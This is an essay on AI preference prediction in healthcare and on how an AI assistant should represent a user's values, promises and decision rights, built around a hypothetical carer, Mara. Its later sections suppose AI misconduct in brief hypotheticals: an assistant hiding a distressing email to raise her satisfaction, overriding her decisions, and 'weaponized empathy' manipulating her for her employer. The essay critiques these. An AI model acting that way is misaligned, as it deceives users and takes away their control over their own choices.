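*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the tube feeding to continue. In such cases, many doctors and courts ask relatives for a substituted judgement, the choice the patient would make if she could.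 But when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than they would by guessing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler had proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's preference from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that it would treat S as a typical young woman. Earp and colleagues therefore propose further training a language model on S's own emails, posts and medical records, along with any questionnaires she had answered about her values. The model would predict whether she would want tube feeding, how much she would want her family to decide, and how certain she would be.

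Nobody had finished and formally tested such a model when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They point to a related prototype that reached an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. But *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which presents the prototype, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants, so its result is weak evidence of what a model could learn from one person's emails. Researchers also have to test predictions on people who can still answer hypothetical questions. They can't ask S, and if she recovered, the experience might have changed what she wanted.

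In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if S wrote something relevant to tube feeding, her family should read it with its date and context, because training a model on it removes the difference between a joke and a considered view. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from other people's writing while sounding like her. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find and quote the patient's own statements. The dilemma is a little too simple, since scattered remarks might together reveal a preference that no single remark states. But a family could check quotations far more easily than they could check the model.

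Even a very accurate prediction of a person's choice may not have the authority of the choice itself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act accordingly. A model can help answer only the question. A polling company that could predict Mara's vote with 99 per cent accuracy would have no right to cast her ballot, and no registrar would marry a couple on a forecast that both would say yes. Until people vote or marry, they can still decide otherwise, even if a prediction that they won't is correct.

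S no longer has that power, so a prediction about her doesn't replace a decision she could make. The alternative is a guess by her husband or parents, and the prediction deserves weight if it is better evidence of what she cared about. The philosopher Ben Schwan distinguishes two concerns that people conflate when they talk about autonomy: whether a choice fits the person's commitments, and whether she controls what is hers to control. An accurate model could help S's family choose in line with her commitments, but it can't give her back control.

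In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) argues that predicting a patient's preferences can honour her identity and relieve her relatives, but he does not count these as benefits to her autonomy. Earp and colleagues respond to the view that accuracy is not enough by comparing the predictive model with a human surrogate. If a relative correctly reports what a patient wanted without understanding why, few people would say that the relative had failed to respect the patient's autonomy. This is a fair point about double standards, but the relative's report carries weight because it passes on something the patient said. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) treats predictions as reconstructions, different in kind from preferences that a patient has formed and authorised.

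A patient could authorise the predictor in advance. Some people care how others work out their wishes and might object to a model that used their social media posts, so Earp and colleagues would let them exclude sources or refuse the model. Others want their families to decide, even if the families guess badly. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, about 22 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025) propose a living will prepared with the predictor's help. If S had read its predictions, corrected them and approved the result, her family would have had her decision to follow, and the model's accuracy would have mattered much less.

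Mara's father may no longer be able to decide where to live. A model trained on his old letters might help her judge what he would have wanted, but she should also listen to what he can still tell her, such as that strangers frighten him. Mara can decide for herself, so if a model predicts that she will go and she decides to stay, the model was wrong and the assistant should not act on the prediction.

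A model that accurately predicts a patient's choices will also reproduce her mistakes about how she would feel. If she once wrote that she would rather die than live with a disability, because she overestimated how unhappy it would make her, the model would predict the same choice. A patient who can still decide for herself can hear a more accurate forecast and reconsider.

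## When a forecasting error counts against a choice

Suppose Mara's assistant tells her that guilt usually fades and that caring for her father will probably leave her satisfaction at 5. If she then decides to stay, going would have been a mistake by her own standards, and she avoided it because of the better forecast. If she goes anyway, her forecasting error made no difference to her choice.

Mara's reply that she isn't doing this to be happy protects her choice only if the choice doesn't depend on the forecast. She may be wrong about whether it does, and about things other than her feelings. An adviser therefore also has to check whether she would change her mind if she believed the corrected forecast, and whether she has false beliefs about her father, her job or the care he could get elsewhere. The adviser also has to check whether she acquired the value she is acting on through pressure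 or deprivation, and whether the reason she gives is her real one.

### Would she change her mind?

She probably would in version B, where she is going only because she fears lasting guilt, but probably not in version A for one more point. The assistant can find out by telling her.

A much larger error could change Mara's mind in version A too. Suppose the assistant had good grounds for predicting a 2. Her promise presumably never covered years of such misery, and someone that unhappy may also be ill, short-tempered or too exhausted to get up at night, so going might fail her father as well. Even a choice made from duty usually has a limit, and a forecasting error counts against the choice if it hides that she will pass that limit. Only Mara can say where the limit is, and she may not have thought about it until someone asks.

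Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe an experiment close to this test. Their team asked people to recall good and bad events and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterward, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg, apparently because they had corrected some of the impact bias.

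The team then tried the exercise on people who were asked what they would sacrifice to avoid paraplegia, a lower-leg amputation, chronic pain or a colostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body). Some said how much of their life they would give up, and others what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The exercise made no significant difference to either answer for any condition. People seem to have accepted that they would be happier than they had thought, yet they wanted to avoid the condition just as much. The choices were hypothetical, and the study could have missed a modest change, but if the aim premise were true, the change should have been clear.

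Patients who already have such conditions give similar answers. Colostomy patients reported moods much like other people's. But when the researchers asked them to imagine having ten years left to live, the median patient would have given up 18 months to have normal bowel function. Patients might exaggerate how happy they are, so Loewenstein and Ubel looked for signs of this. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from their clinic and half that it was a university survey of people in the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction. In another study, patients with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, much as healthy people did, so their higher ratings of their own illness didn't come from using the scale differently.

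Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that measures of happiness leave out things people care about, such as what they are able to do, even if they rarely do it. I think this is probably right, but the colostomy patients could be making a forecasting error. They may overestimate how much happier a cure would make them, just as healthy people overestimate how miserable a colostomy would make them. The adaptation exercise doesn't rule this out, because it concerned getting used to an illness, not to being well again. Testing this would require a similar exercise with patients who are thinking about recovery.

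Another result is harder to explain by adding up satisfaction. Loewenstein and other colleagues described pairs of patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care. One patient in each pair had less pain, more say in treatment or better support for the family. Respondents were asked how much earlier that patient would have to die for the two lives to be equally good overall. The median answers were between seven and eight months, although the better care lasted only one month. Respondents seem to have cared about how a life ends as well as how many good months it contains. Mara may care about her father's last years in the same way, and a yearly satisfaction score for either of them would not measure that concern.

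### False beliefs about other things

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) imagines a man about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She says she would pull his arm away even if he refused to believe her. He is mistaken about what is in the glass, and the mistake defeats his purpose whether he is drinking for pleasure or to win a bet.

Mara could be making a less drastic version of this mistake. Suppose her father once told a neighbour that he would rather live in a care home than have his daughter wash him. In version A, this bears directly on her reason for going, because what she owes him depends partly on what he wants from her. She might still go if she thinks he said it to spare her. In version B, she expects guilt because she believes she would be abandoning him. If he would prefer the home, that belief is false and she might never feel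 guilty.

Mara may also be wrong that she has to resign to look after him, since her employer might hold her job open for two years. Mistakes like these can matter more than the difference between a 6 and a 5. They are also easier to check than a forecast of her satisfaction in three years, because she can ring the neighbour or read her contract.

The reply doesn't defend a choice based on factual errors. If anything, such errors matter more when someone isn't choosing for the sake of her own feelings, because she needs to be right about whatever she is choosing for.

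### Values formed under pressure

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person stops wanting something because she can't have it, without deciding to stop. Elster found it much less troubling when people deliberately train themselves to want what is available. He thought adaptive preferences were a problem for any theory that judges a society by how far it gives people what they want, since people may want little only because they have never had the chance of more.

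Mara isn't quite in the fox's position, because she could keep her job. The more likely worry is that her sense of duty in version A comes from family pressure. Perhaps she was taught that daughters, rather than sons, should nurse their parents. But people also learn at home not to lie or steal, and nobody thinks less of honesty for that. An adviser who wants to discredit Mara's value has to show something wrong with it besides where it came from.

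Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that it can be perfectly rational to act on an adaptive preference if the person endorses it. But the upbringing that shaped Mara's preference may also have shaped what she endorses. One partial check is to ask her whether a brother with the same history would owe their father the same care. If she thinks he would, her duty doesn't look like something her family reserved for girls; if not, she may want to reconsider it. In version B, her motive fails Bruckner's endorsement test more easily because she would be glad to be rid of the guilt.

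Even if Mara's value fails the test, she shouldn't necessarily do whatever would satisfy her most, because people's satisfaction also adapts to their circumstances. Sen argued in the 1980s that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment can hide how badly off they are. An assistant that distrusts Mara's sense of duty because her circumstances shaped it has the same reason to distrust her rating of 7 for her present life.

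### Reasons made up afterwards

People sometimes sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this with a card trick in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one, and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter on the most generous count. Many who didn't notice gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he had chosen the woman in the photograph because he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

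Faces in a photograph matter little to most people, but psychologists have had similar results with moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues. A trick questionnaire then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued at least once for the opposite of what they had marked. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

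So Mara's statement that she owes it to her father is weaker evidence of her motive than it seems. She might be afraid of guilt, or bored with her job and glad of a respectable way out. But the experiments don't show that people usually lack reasons, let alone that the hidden reason is always a wish to feel good. The man who praised the earrings presumably had some reason for preferring the other face.

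Mara's actions are better evidence than her words. If she has driven to her father's house every weekend for two years, including weekends when he wouldn't remember the visit and nobody else would know, version A is more believable. If she began to talk about duty the day after her aunt called her selfish, version B is more believable. She could be wrong about herself in version B too, because some people find talk of duty pompous and say they would feel guilty when they mean that acting otherwise would be wrong.

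### Putting numbers on the correction

Many people choose for several reasons, including their own happiness. Suppose Mara considers her happiness, her sense of purpose, her family's happiness and her control over her life. The survey of Cornell students by Benjamin and colleagues provides a rough weight for each. For each one, Mara compares staying with going on a scale from −3 (staying is definitely better) to +3 (going is definitely better), with 0 for no difference. She first rates happiness −1, and the assistant persuades her to change it to −2.

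| | Weight | Rating | Score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 | −1, then −2 | −0.46 | −0.92 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 | +3 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Family happiness | 0.08 | +3 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Control over her life | 0.08 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Total | | | +0.06 | −0.40 |

If we treat zero as the tipping point, the total narrowly favours going before the correction and favours staying after it. A better forecast of one thing she cares about changes the answer, even though she also cares about other things. Forecasts therefore remain relevant even if we reject the aim premise, because someone who weighs her happiness against purpose and family still needs to know roughly how happy she will be.

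But the result depends heavily on the weights, which are averages over all the students and ten very different decisions. With the weights from the internship question (0.27 for happiness, 0.21 for family happiness and 0.17 for purpose), and leaving out control, Mara's total is +0.87 before the correction and +0.60 after it. Her −1 for control would make the corrected total negative only if control had more than twice the weight of happiness. Leaving a job to look after a parent is more like choosing an internship than choosing an apple, but neither set of weights describes Mara. The weights also describe how students say they would choose, including any mistakes from lay rationalism.

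The ratings are a bigger problem. Students could say that an option was "possibly", "probably" or "definitely" better, so their ratings recorded how sure they were, not how much better they expected it to be. A rating of −2 instead of −1 means that Mara is more confident she would be happier if she stayed, not that she expects twice the loss. In version A she is already sure that she would be happier staying, so she should answer −3 whether she expects a 6 or a 5. Her total is then −0.86 on both forecasts, and the assistant's correction doesn't change it. To weigh a loss of satisfaction, an assistant would need a measure of its size, which these ratings don't provide.

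Even a better measure would leave out what matters most in version A, Mara's obligation to keep her promise. None of the twelve aspects in the survey is an obligation, so the promise can affect the total only if keeping it gives her a sense of purpose or makes her family happy. If she treats the promise as a binding constraint, she first rules out the options that would break it and then chooses the best of those that remain. If going is the only option left, she goes whether its score is +0.06, −0.40 or −0.86, so correcting the forecast doesn't change her choice.

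The correction could still affect how she keeps her promise. She might be able to move in with her father, have him live with her, or pay someone to sit with him two days a week. If all three would honour the promise, the option that leaves her least worn out is better, and a good forecast could help her find it.

### What a better forecaster may do

Someone who finds a mistake in Mara's reasoning can tell her, ask her questions, suggest that she wait, refuse to help, or override her. Jacob Erickson (2026) allows for several of these responses in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, which argues that conversational AI should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or doctor who must act in a client's best interests and not profit at the client's expense. In practice, the duty could fall on the companies that build and run these systems. A fiduciary assistant would admit uncertainty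 and gently challenge a user's impulses. It would refuse some requests, such as one for advice on self-harm, but could give information about vaping with a warning.

It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest. If Mara's employer pays for the assistant, she should know that before it predicts she will regret leaving. This seems the most useful part of the proposal for someone in her position, because she can't easily check the forecast and needs to know who might gain from it.

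The proposal doesn't settle when an assistant may act against a user's decision, because that depends on what her best interests are. If they consist in satisfaction, a loyal assistant might try to keep Mara in her job. Erickson's examples of fiduciaries differ on whether they may overrule the person they serve. A parent may overrule a small child, whereas a lawyer who thinks a settlement is excellent still can't accept it without the client's agreement. Erickson wants an adviser that respects autonomy and isn't a moral authority, which is closer to the lawyer. The lawyer also seems the right model for an adult like Mara.

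Informing Mara is the easiest step to justify, since in either version she may want to know that the assistant expects a 5 and how uncertain that prediction is. But repeating it every morning could wear her down without giving her any new reason. Conly points out that people might sometimes prefer being forced to being constantly hectored.

The assistant could ask Mara questions to find out whether she is closer to version A or B, such as whether she would still go if she knew that the guilt would be gone in a year. But it should be careful how it describes her earlier answers. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended views they had never held because a form listed those views as theirs. If the assistant wrongly told Mara that she had always put her career first, she might likewise give reasons for a priority she never had.

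Suggesting a delay makes most sense in version B. Mara could stay at work for three months while a carer came in, and find out whether the guilt faded. Waiting is riskier in version A, because her father has dementia and may no longer recognize her by the end of the delay. The assistant should mention that risk when it suggests waiting.

If Mara can manage without the assistant, its refusal to help leaves the decision with her. She can write her own resignation letter in ten minutes. But if the assistant controls her email and bank account, a refusal could stop her altogether and would amount to overriding her decision. Erickson suggests considering how severe, likely and immediate a harm is, and whether it falls on other people. Those considerations might justify refusing to help someone hurt herself, but they hardly justify refusing to send a letter because its author may be a point less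 satisfied.

Conly makes the strongest case for overriding people's choices. She would ban cigarettes and make restaurants reduce their portions, because she thinks education and incentives have failed. About a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, after decades of warnings. Her argument challenges the suggestion that an adviser need only tell Mara about her mistake. Mara might accept that guilt usually fades but be unable to imagine hers fading, much as smokers know the statistics and still smoke.

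But Conly's view is closer to the reply than the title of her book suggests. She rejects forcing people to live what others consider a good life, and measures their welfare by how far they achieve their own ends. She allows coercion only if it prevents something that conflicts with a person's long-term ends, and only if it works. Its benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks, including how people feel about it, and no other method can do better. In version A, keeping Mara in her job fails the first condition, because it would frustrate her own end. In version B it might serve her end, but a conversation or a three-month trial would probably do so with far fewer drawbacks. The assistant's forecast about one woman's guilt is also far less well supported than the link between smoking and cancer.

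Conly doesn't think coercion is worthwhile for marriages or careers, partly because nobody can predict well enough who will succeed, and partly because people value making these choices themselves, even when they choose badly. As an example of poor prediction, twelve publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. If AI systems became much better forecasters, the first reason would no longer hold, leaving only the value of choosing. Conly would weigh the loss of that value against the benefits of coercion, and exempts no area of life in principle. Anyone who thinks Mara's decision is hers however good the forecasts become must therefore disagree with Conly.

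In *Paternalism and Respect for Autonomy* (1990), the philosopher Danny Scoccia argues that interfering with a person's choice can be compatible with respect for her autonomy if she would consent to it when fully rational, judged by her own values. That allows an adviser to correct her choice of means while leaving her ends alone. In version B, going is a poor means to avoiding guilt if the guilt would soon fade. The argument can also apply to version A, where the end is duty rather than happiness. If Mara wants her father to have the care he deserves, and a home would provide it better, an adviser could claim to be serving her end by stopping her from going.

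The reply is only that Mara's end is not to feel good, so it doesn't answer this in general. But means and ends are hard to separate in her case. Mara has to decide whether excellent care from strangers would give her father what she owes him, and an adviser who decides this for her has chosen part of her end. The adviser can give her the evidence about the home without making that decision.

Overriding Mara's choice is easier to defend when she can't be told about a mistake in time and the damage would be permanent. Suppose she has told the assistant to pay her life savings to a care agency as a deposit, and while she is on a plane to her father's town, it discovers that the agency is a fraud. It should hold the payment until she lands. Whether she is going out of duty or to escape guilt, she doesn't want to give her money to a thief, and she can still send it once she has heard the evidence.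 With her resignation letter, the assistant can reach her before the letter goes out. In version B, it could put her in touch with people who stayed at work so she can ask how long their guilt lasted. If she still wants to go after talking to them, it should send the letter.

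## What an assistant must model to respect these aims

An assistant needs some record of what Mara is trying to do if it is to send her resignation letter but hold back her payment to a fraudulent care agency. That record can include the forecast that her satisfaction will be at 5. But if the assistant ranks every option by predicted satisfaction alone, it will make a different mistake for each thing it has left out.

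### What a satisfaction score leaves out

People care about things in the world, but a satisfaction score measures only how they feel. Suppose a neighbour emails Mara to say that her father fell in the night. Her week will be more pleasant if she never reads the email, so an assistant that ranks options by her satisfaction has a reason to hide it. To avoid this, the assistant has to represent her father's condition separately from her beliefs about it.

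The assistant also has to represent what Mara owes, and to whom. Perhaps she promised her brother that she would ring him before agreeing to sell their father's house. A buyer then makes a good offer that expires at noon. Even an excellent forecast of Mara's satisfaction after the sale would leave out her promise to her brother. A useful record of the promise would include what she has to do, for whom, by when, and who can release her from it. The assistant would then know to help her reach her brother, since she can't release herself.

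Any score that adds up considerations lets a large enough gain in one offset a loss in another, but there are some Mara will not trade. A sedative might keep her father in bed at night and give her three more hours of sleep, raising her rating by more than a point. If she refuses to have him drugged for her convenience, the assistant should drop that option before it compares the rest. It can also make the opposite mistake of treating every strong remark as a rule. "I'm never flying with that airline again" is usually said in anger, and a cheap direct flight to her father's town might change her mind.

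Projects and identities last longer than the options an assistant compares. Every Sunday, Mara records her father's stories about the fishing boats he worked on, while he can still tell them. On any given Sunday, a walk with friends would probably satisfy her a little more. An assistant that planned each Sunday by predicted satisfaction could choose the walk every week for a year, predict correctly each time, and leave her with no recordings. It needs to know that these afternoons belong to one project, and that she records the stories as his daughter.

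Two plans can also lead to the same result and score even though Mara chose one and the assistant chose the other. She may be glad never to think about electricity tariffs again, but want to pick the chair for her father's room herself. The assistant therefore needs to know, for each type of decision, whether to act alone, make a suggestion or stay out of it. People draw distinctions like this without much prompting. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short statements by people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Many respondents separated what the model should do by default from what it should do only on request.

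Mara may not endorse what she does, or even what she enjoys. If she spends an hour most nights on videos that she enjoys at the time but later wishes she hadn't watched, an assistant that learns from her behaviour will find her more videos. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. The assistant has to record which motives Mara endorses, and will often have to ask her.

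Finally, the assistant needs to record a confidence level, a source and a date for each entry. Its satisfaction forecast might be based on data on thousands of carers, while its only evidence of a promise is one sentence in an old email. A single score can hide this difference, and whatever is easiest to measure then tends to dominate. Separate confidence levels also help the assistant notice when it is unsure about something important and should find out more.

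### The two Maras written out

Both Maras plan to leave their jobs and both forecast a 6. A fuller record separates them.

| What the assistant represents | Version A: she owes it to him | Version B: she fears lasting guilt |
|---|---|---|
| What she cares about in the world | That her father has good care, and that she gives it | Her father's welfare, though this isn't what decides the matter |
| What she owes, and to whom | Her care, to her father | Perhaps the same, but she isn't going for that reason |
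| What she will not trade | Her duty to him for her own comfort, up to a limit she may not have named | Nothing known so far, since she is giving up her job to feel better |
| Projects and identities | Being his daughter through the illness; her career | Her career; being his daughter, mixed up with the guilt |
| Decisions she keeps | Whether to go and when to stop | Whether to go and when to stop |
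| Endorsement | She approves of her motive | She would be glad to lose the guilt |
| Use of the satisfaction forecast | A cost she should know about | The main consideration |
| Least certain entry | What her father wants, and where her limit lies | How long the guilt would last if she stayed |

Mara may use the words "duty" and "guilt" loosely, so the assistant could instead ask, "If you stayed, and a year from now you no longer felt bad about it, would staying have been all right?" In version B, her reason for going disappears once the guilt fades, so she should say yes. In version A, she should say no, because she would still have failed her father even if she no longer felt bad about it.

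One answer still leaves some doubt. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking that the two versions are equally likely. It expects nine in ten people like A to answer no, but also three in ten people like B, because no is the more respectable answer. If Mara says no, the probability of version A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

With these invented figures, an assistant that treated her answer as proof would be wrong about one in four such women. She may also have both motives, and then it helps to ask whether either would be enough on its own.

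### Could one utility function do all this?

A decision theorist may reply that the whole table fits into a single utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers, as long as the outcomes are described in enough detail. One outcome would be "Mara keeps her promise, decides for herself and is at 5", and another would be "Mara breaks her promise because someone deceived her, and is at 7". Edelman and colleagues think utility functions are a poor tool for representing values, but they accept that these functions can technically model concern for others, social roles and the following of norms.

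The formal point is correct, at least for consistent choices among a finite number of options. Let K be 1 if Mara keeps her promise and 0 if she breaks it, and let S be her satisfaction out of ten. Then

U = 100K + S

gives going a value of 105 on the assistant's forecast and staying a value of 7. No gain in satisfaction can make up for the broken promise, because S never exceeds 10. So Mara's aims are not beyond mathematics. But the formula doesn't help the argument for override, which needs her to maximise S.

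When outcomes are uncertain, a weight of 100 no longer guarantees that the function puts the promise first. Suppose one care arrangement gives Mara a 99 per cent chance of keeping her promise and a satisfaction of 5, while another gives her a 97 per cent chance and an 8. Their expected values are 99 + 5 = 104 and 97 + 8 = 105, so the function favours the riskier one. Raising the weight to 10,000 reverses the ranking, but then reducing the risk of breaking the promise by 0.1 percentage points counts as much as the entire ten-point satisfaction scale. An assistant using this weight might advise Mara never to take a weekend off in case the trains stopped running.

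The standard theorem behind expected utility assumes that people will accept some small enough risk to one thing for a gain in another. Someone who would accept no extra risk of breaking a promise, however tiny, for any gain in comfort violates that assumption. Most people who say they won't break a promise probably do accept small risks of breaking it, but the assistant can't tell how small from their choices between guaranteed outcomes and has to learn this separately.

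Decision rights cause a further difficulty. If a utility function treats "Mara decided for herself" only as a good feature of outcomes, an assistant that maximises it could take one decision away from her today to secure three for her next year. Respecting her authority means leaving today's decision to her. A designer could add a heavy penalty for any override by the assistant, and the result would still be a utility function. But the designer must know about decision rights to write the penalty, so someone has to draw up the list before writing the function.

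Learning the function is harder still. If ten yes-or-no facts matter to Mara, they can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. She can't rank them all, so the assistant must make assumptions about which facts matter and how they fit together. Edelman and colleagues add that an interviewer needs some idea of what values are like even to choose the questions. To find out whether a person values integrity, the interviewer has to know that it shows up in choices between truth and kindness, or in promises kept under pressure.

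Companies commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that these comparisons don't record why someone preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether she was thinking of herself or the public. In the statements they analysed, 49 per cent of people asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views.

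Reasons matter most when the facts change. If the assistant has stored only that Mara ranks going above staying, it can't tell that this ranking might change when it learns that her father would prefer a care home. If it has also stored her reason, "because he wants me there", it can see that the reason may no longer hold and tell her what he said.

Using a single total is more awkward when the assistant is unsure which version of Mara it is dealing with. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of version A, in which staying would mean failing her father. In version B, if the guilt fades, she would lose two points by going (5 instead of 7) and gain nothing. If failing her father is as bad as losing 10 points, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 from staying and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from going, so staying looks better. If it is as bad as losing 30 points, the expected loss from staying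 is 3, and going looks better. The choice then depends on the designer's exchange rate, even though the assistant could quickly ask Mara.

### Which value explains the choice?

An assistant that watches someone choose will usually find several values that could explain the choices. For example, a patient might keep picking doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that she wants a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which conclusion language models draw.

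The researchers first showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. In every choice, a deep value and a surface feature went together. For example, the user might always prefer a formally worded option that avoided harm to an informally worded one that promoted justice. The researchers then swapped the features and had the model predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that avoided harm or a formally worded one that promoted justice. The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. People had rated the surface features as shallow.

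Nine models followed the deep value 30 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and more examples didn't help. Telling the models to follow the deep value raised the figure to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Fidelity, the duty that includes keeping one's word, was among the values the models followed least, which is a bad sign for version A.

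The models weren't making a logical error, because the earlier choices supported both explanations equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case for this reason, and say that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable. The result shows which explanation the models default to when the evidence is neutral. None of the models was newer than April 2025, so the 30 per cent figure may not describe current ones.

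A follow-up check is more useful for designing an assistant. When models were told which values the options embodied, they matched them with high accuracy, but they had trouble inferring the value from the choices. Mara can make that inference unnecessary by telling her assistant why she chooses as she does, though people don't always know their own reasons.

### Values as criteria of attention

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which define how values are structured but not which ones people should hold. One of their main examples is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues that treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. It has to matter to the person for more than its usefulness, so getting rich doesn't qualify if someone wants money only for what it buys.

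In that method, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began by wanting it to reply, "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they considered whether the girl would have a chance to talk to trusted people with more life experience, and whether the answer would connect her choice to her faith. People who disagree about abortion could share these criteria. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

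That is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but a fair procedure can still describe a participant badly. The interviewing model may have led some people from a blunt opinion to a gentler one that they wouldn't have reached themselves. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about long conversations in general, where it becomes hard to separate what users want from suggestions they have merely accepted. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

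Criteria of attention suggest another way to tell the two Maras apart, which is whether she attends to her father or to her own future feelings. When she thinks about leaving her job, she may keep asking whether he is frightened at night and whether he still recognises her, or how she would feel if something happened while she was at the office. This clue could mislead an assistant, since people who act from duty also worry about guilt. It also doesn't show who can release her from a promise, so the assistant needs a record of obligations as well.

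### What the developers write down

AI companies mostly describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose. Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models in *Claude's constitution*, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues object that prose principles don't specify how one principle bears on another. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model instructed to be helpful still has to work out whether that means helping him pass or helping him learn.

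Mara's assistant would face the same difficulty with an instruction to respect her autonomy and care about her wellbeing. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version of the document, OpenAI summarised one part as explaining how the model balances user autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. Applying that balance to Mara's case requires deciding whether a lower satisfaction score counts as harm. If it does, the assistant has grounds for resisting many choices that people make out of love or duty, but if harm means something more like injury or abuse, a fall from 6 to 5 gives it no such grounds.

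Anthropic puts more emphasis on giving reasons. In *Claude's new constitution*, it says that the constitution directly shapes training, and that explaining its intentions thoroughly should be more likely to cultivate good values. This partly answers Edelman and colleagues, because a model that has learned why autonomy matters can draw on those reasons when autonomy conflicts with wellbeing. But Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution. A sentence about autonomy in either company's text is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will treat Mara.

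A direct test would give a model the same plan and forecasts in two cases, one with evidence for version A and the other with evidence for version B, and check whether its advice differs. OpenAI has released some of its evaluation prompts, so outsiders could add cases like these. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. The same argument applies to an assistant's record of its user, because Mara can't dispute an entry she can't see.

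### Intrusion and error

A record of someone's promises, loyalties and limits is more intimate than a forecast of her mood. For *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted for about a month with Day, a friendly chatbot whose instructions didn't mention values. Each sent it an average of 159 messages about things like work, food and friends. In two-hour interviews, the researchers then showed them what a language model had inferred about them, including a map of the topics that seemed to matter in their lives.

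Participants rated the map's accuracy 3.95 out of 5 on average, and 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But 17 were worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. One said the level of detail made her feel "exposed". Another had felt that Day was like a person, then realized it had been taking notes in the background.

The profiles also systematically overestimated how much participants valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition, compared with their answers to a standard values questionnaire. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers to the one the model had inferred. The sample was small, and the participants were in their twenties and recruited through the researchers' contacts, so these errors may not be typical. But if Mara's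 assistant had the same bias, it would overestimate her wish for independence and underestimate what she thinks she owes her father.

Some errors came from what people happened to talk about. One participant said that if she kept telling the chatbot about her job, its impression of her would be all about her job. Mara might use her assistant mostly at work and never mention her father, because she discusses him with her brother. Thousands of messages about deadlines would then give the assistant a detailed but badly lopsided picture of her.

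A record that looks accurate can also make its user less careful. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive or misdirect them. An assistant that served Mara's employer and knew how much she loved her father could tell her that keeping her salary was the most loving thing she could do for him. The claim might be true, which would make the manipulation hard to spot.

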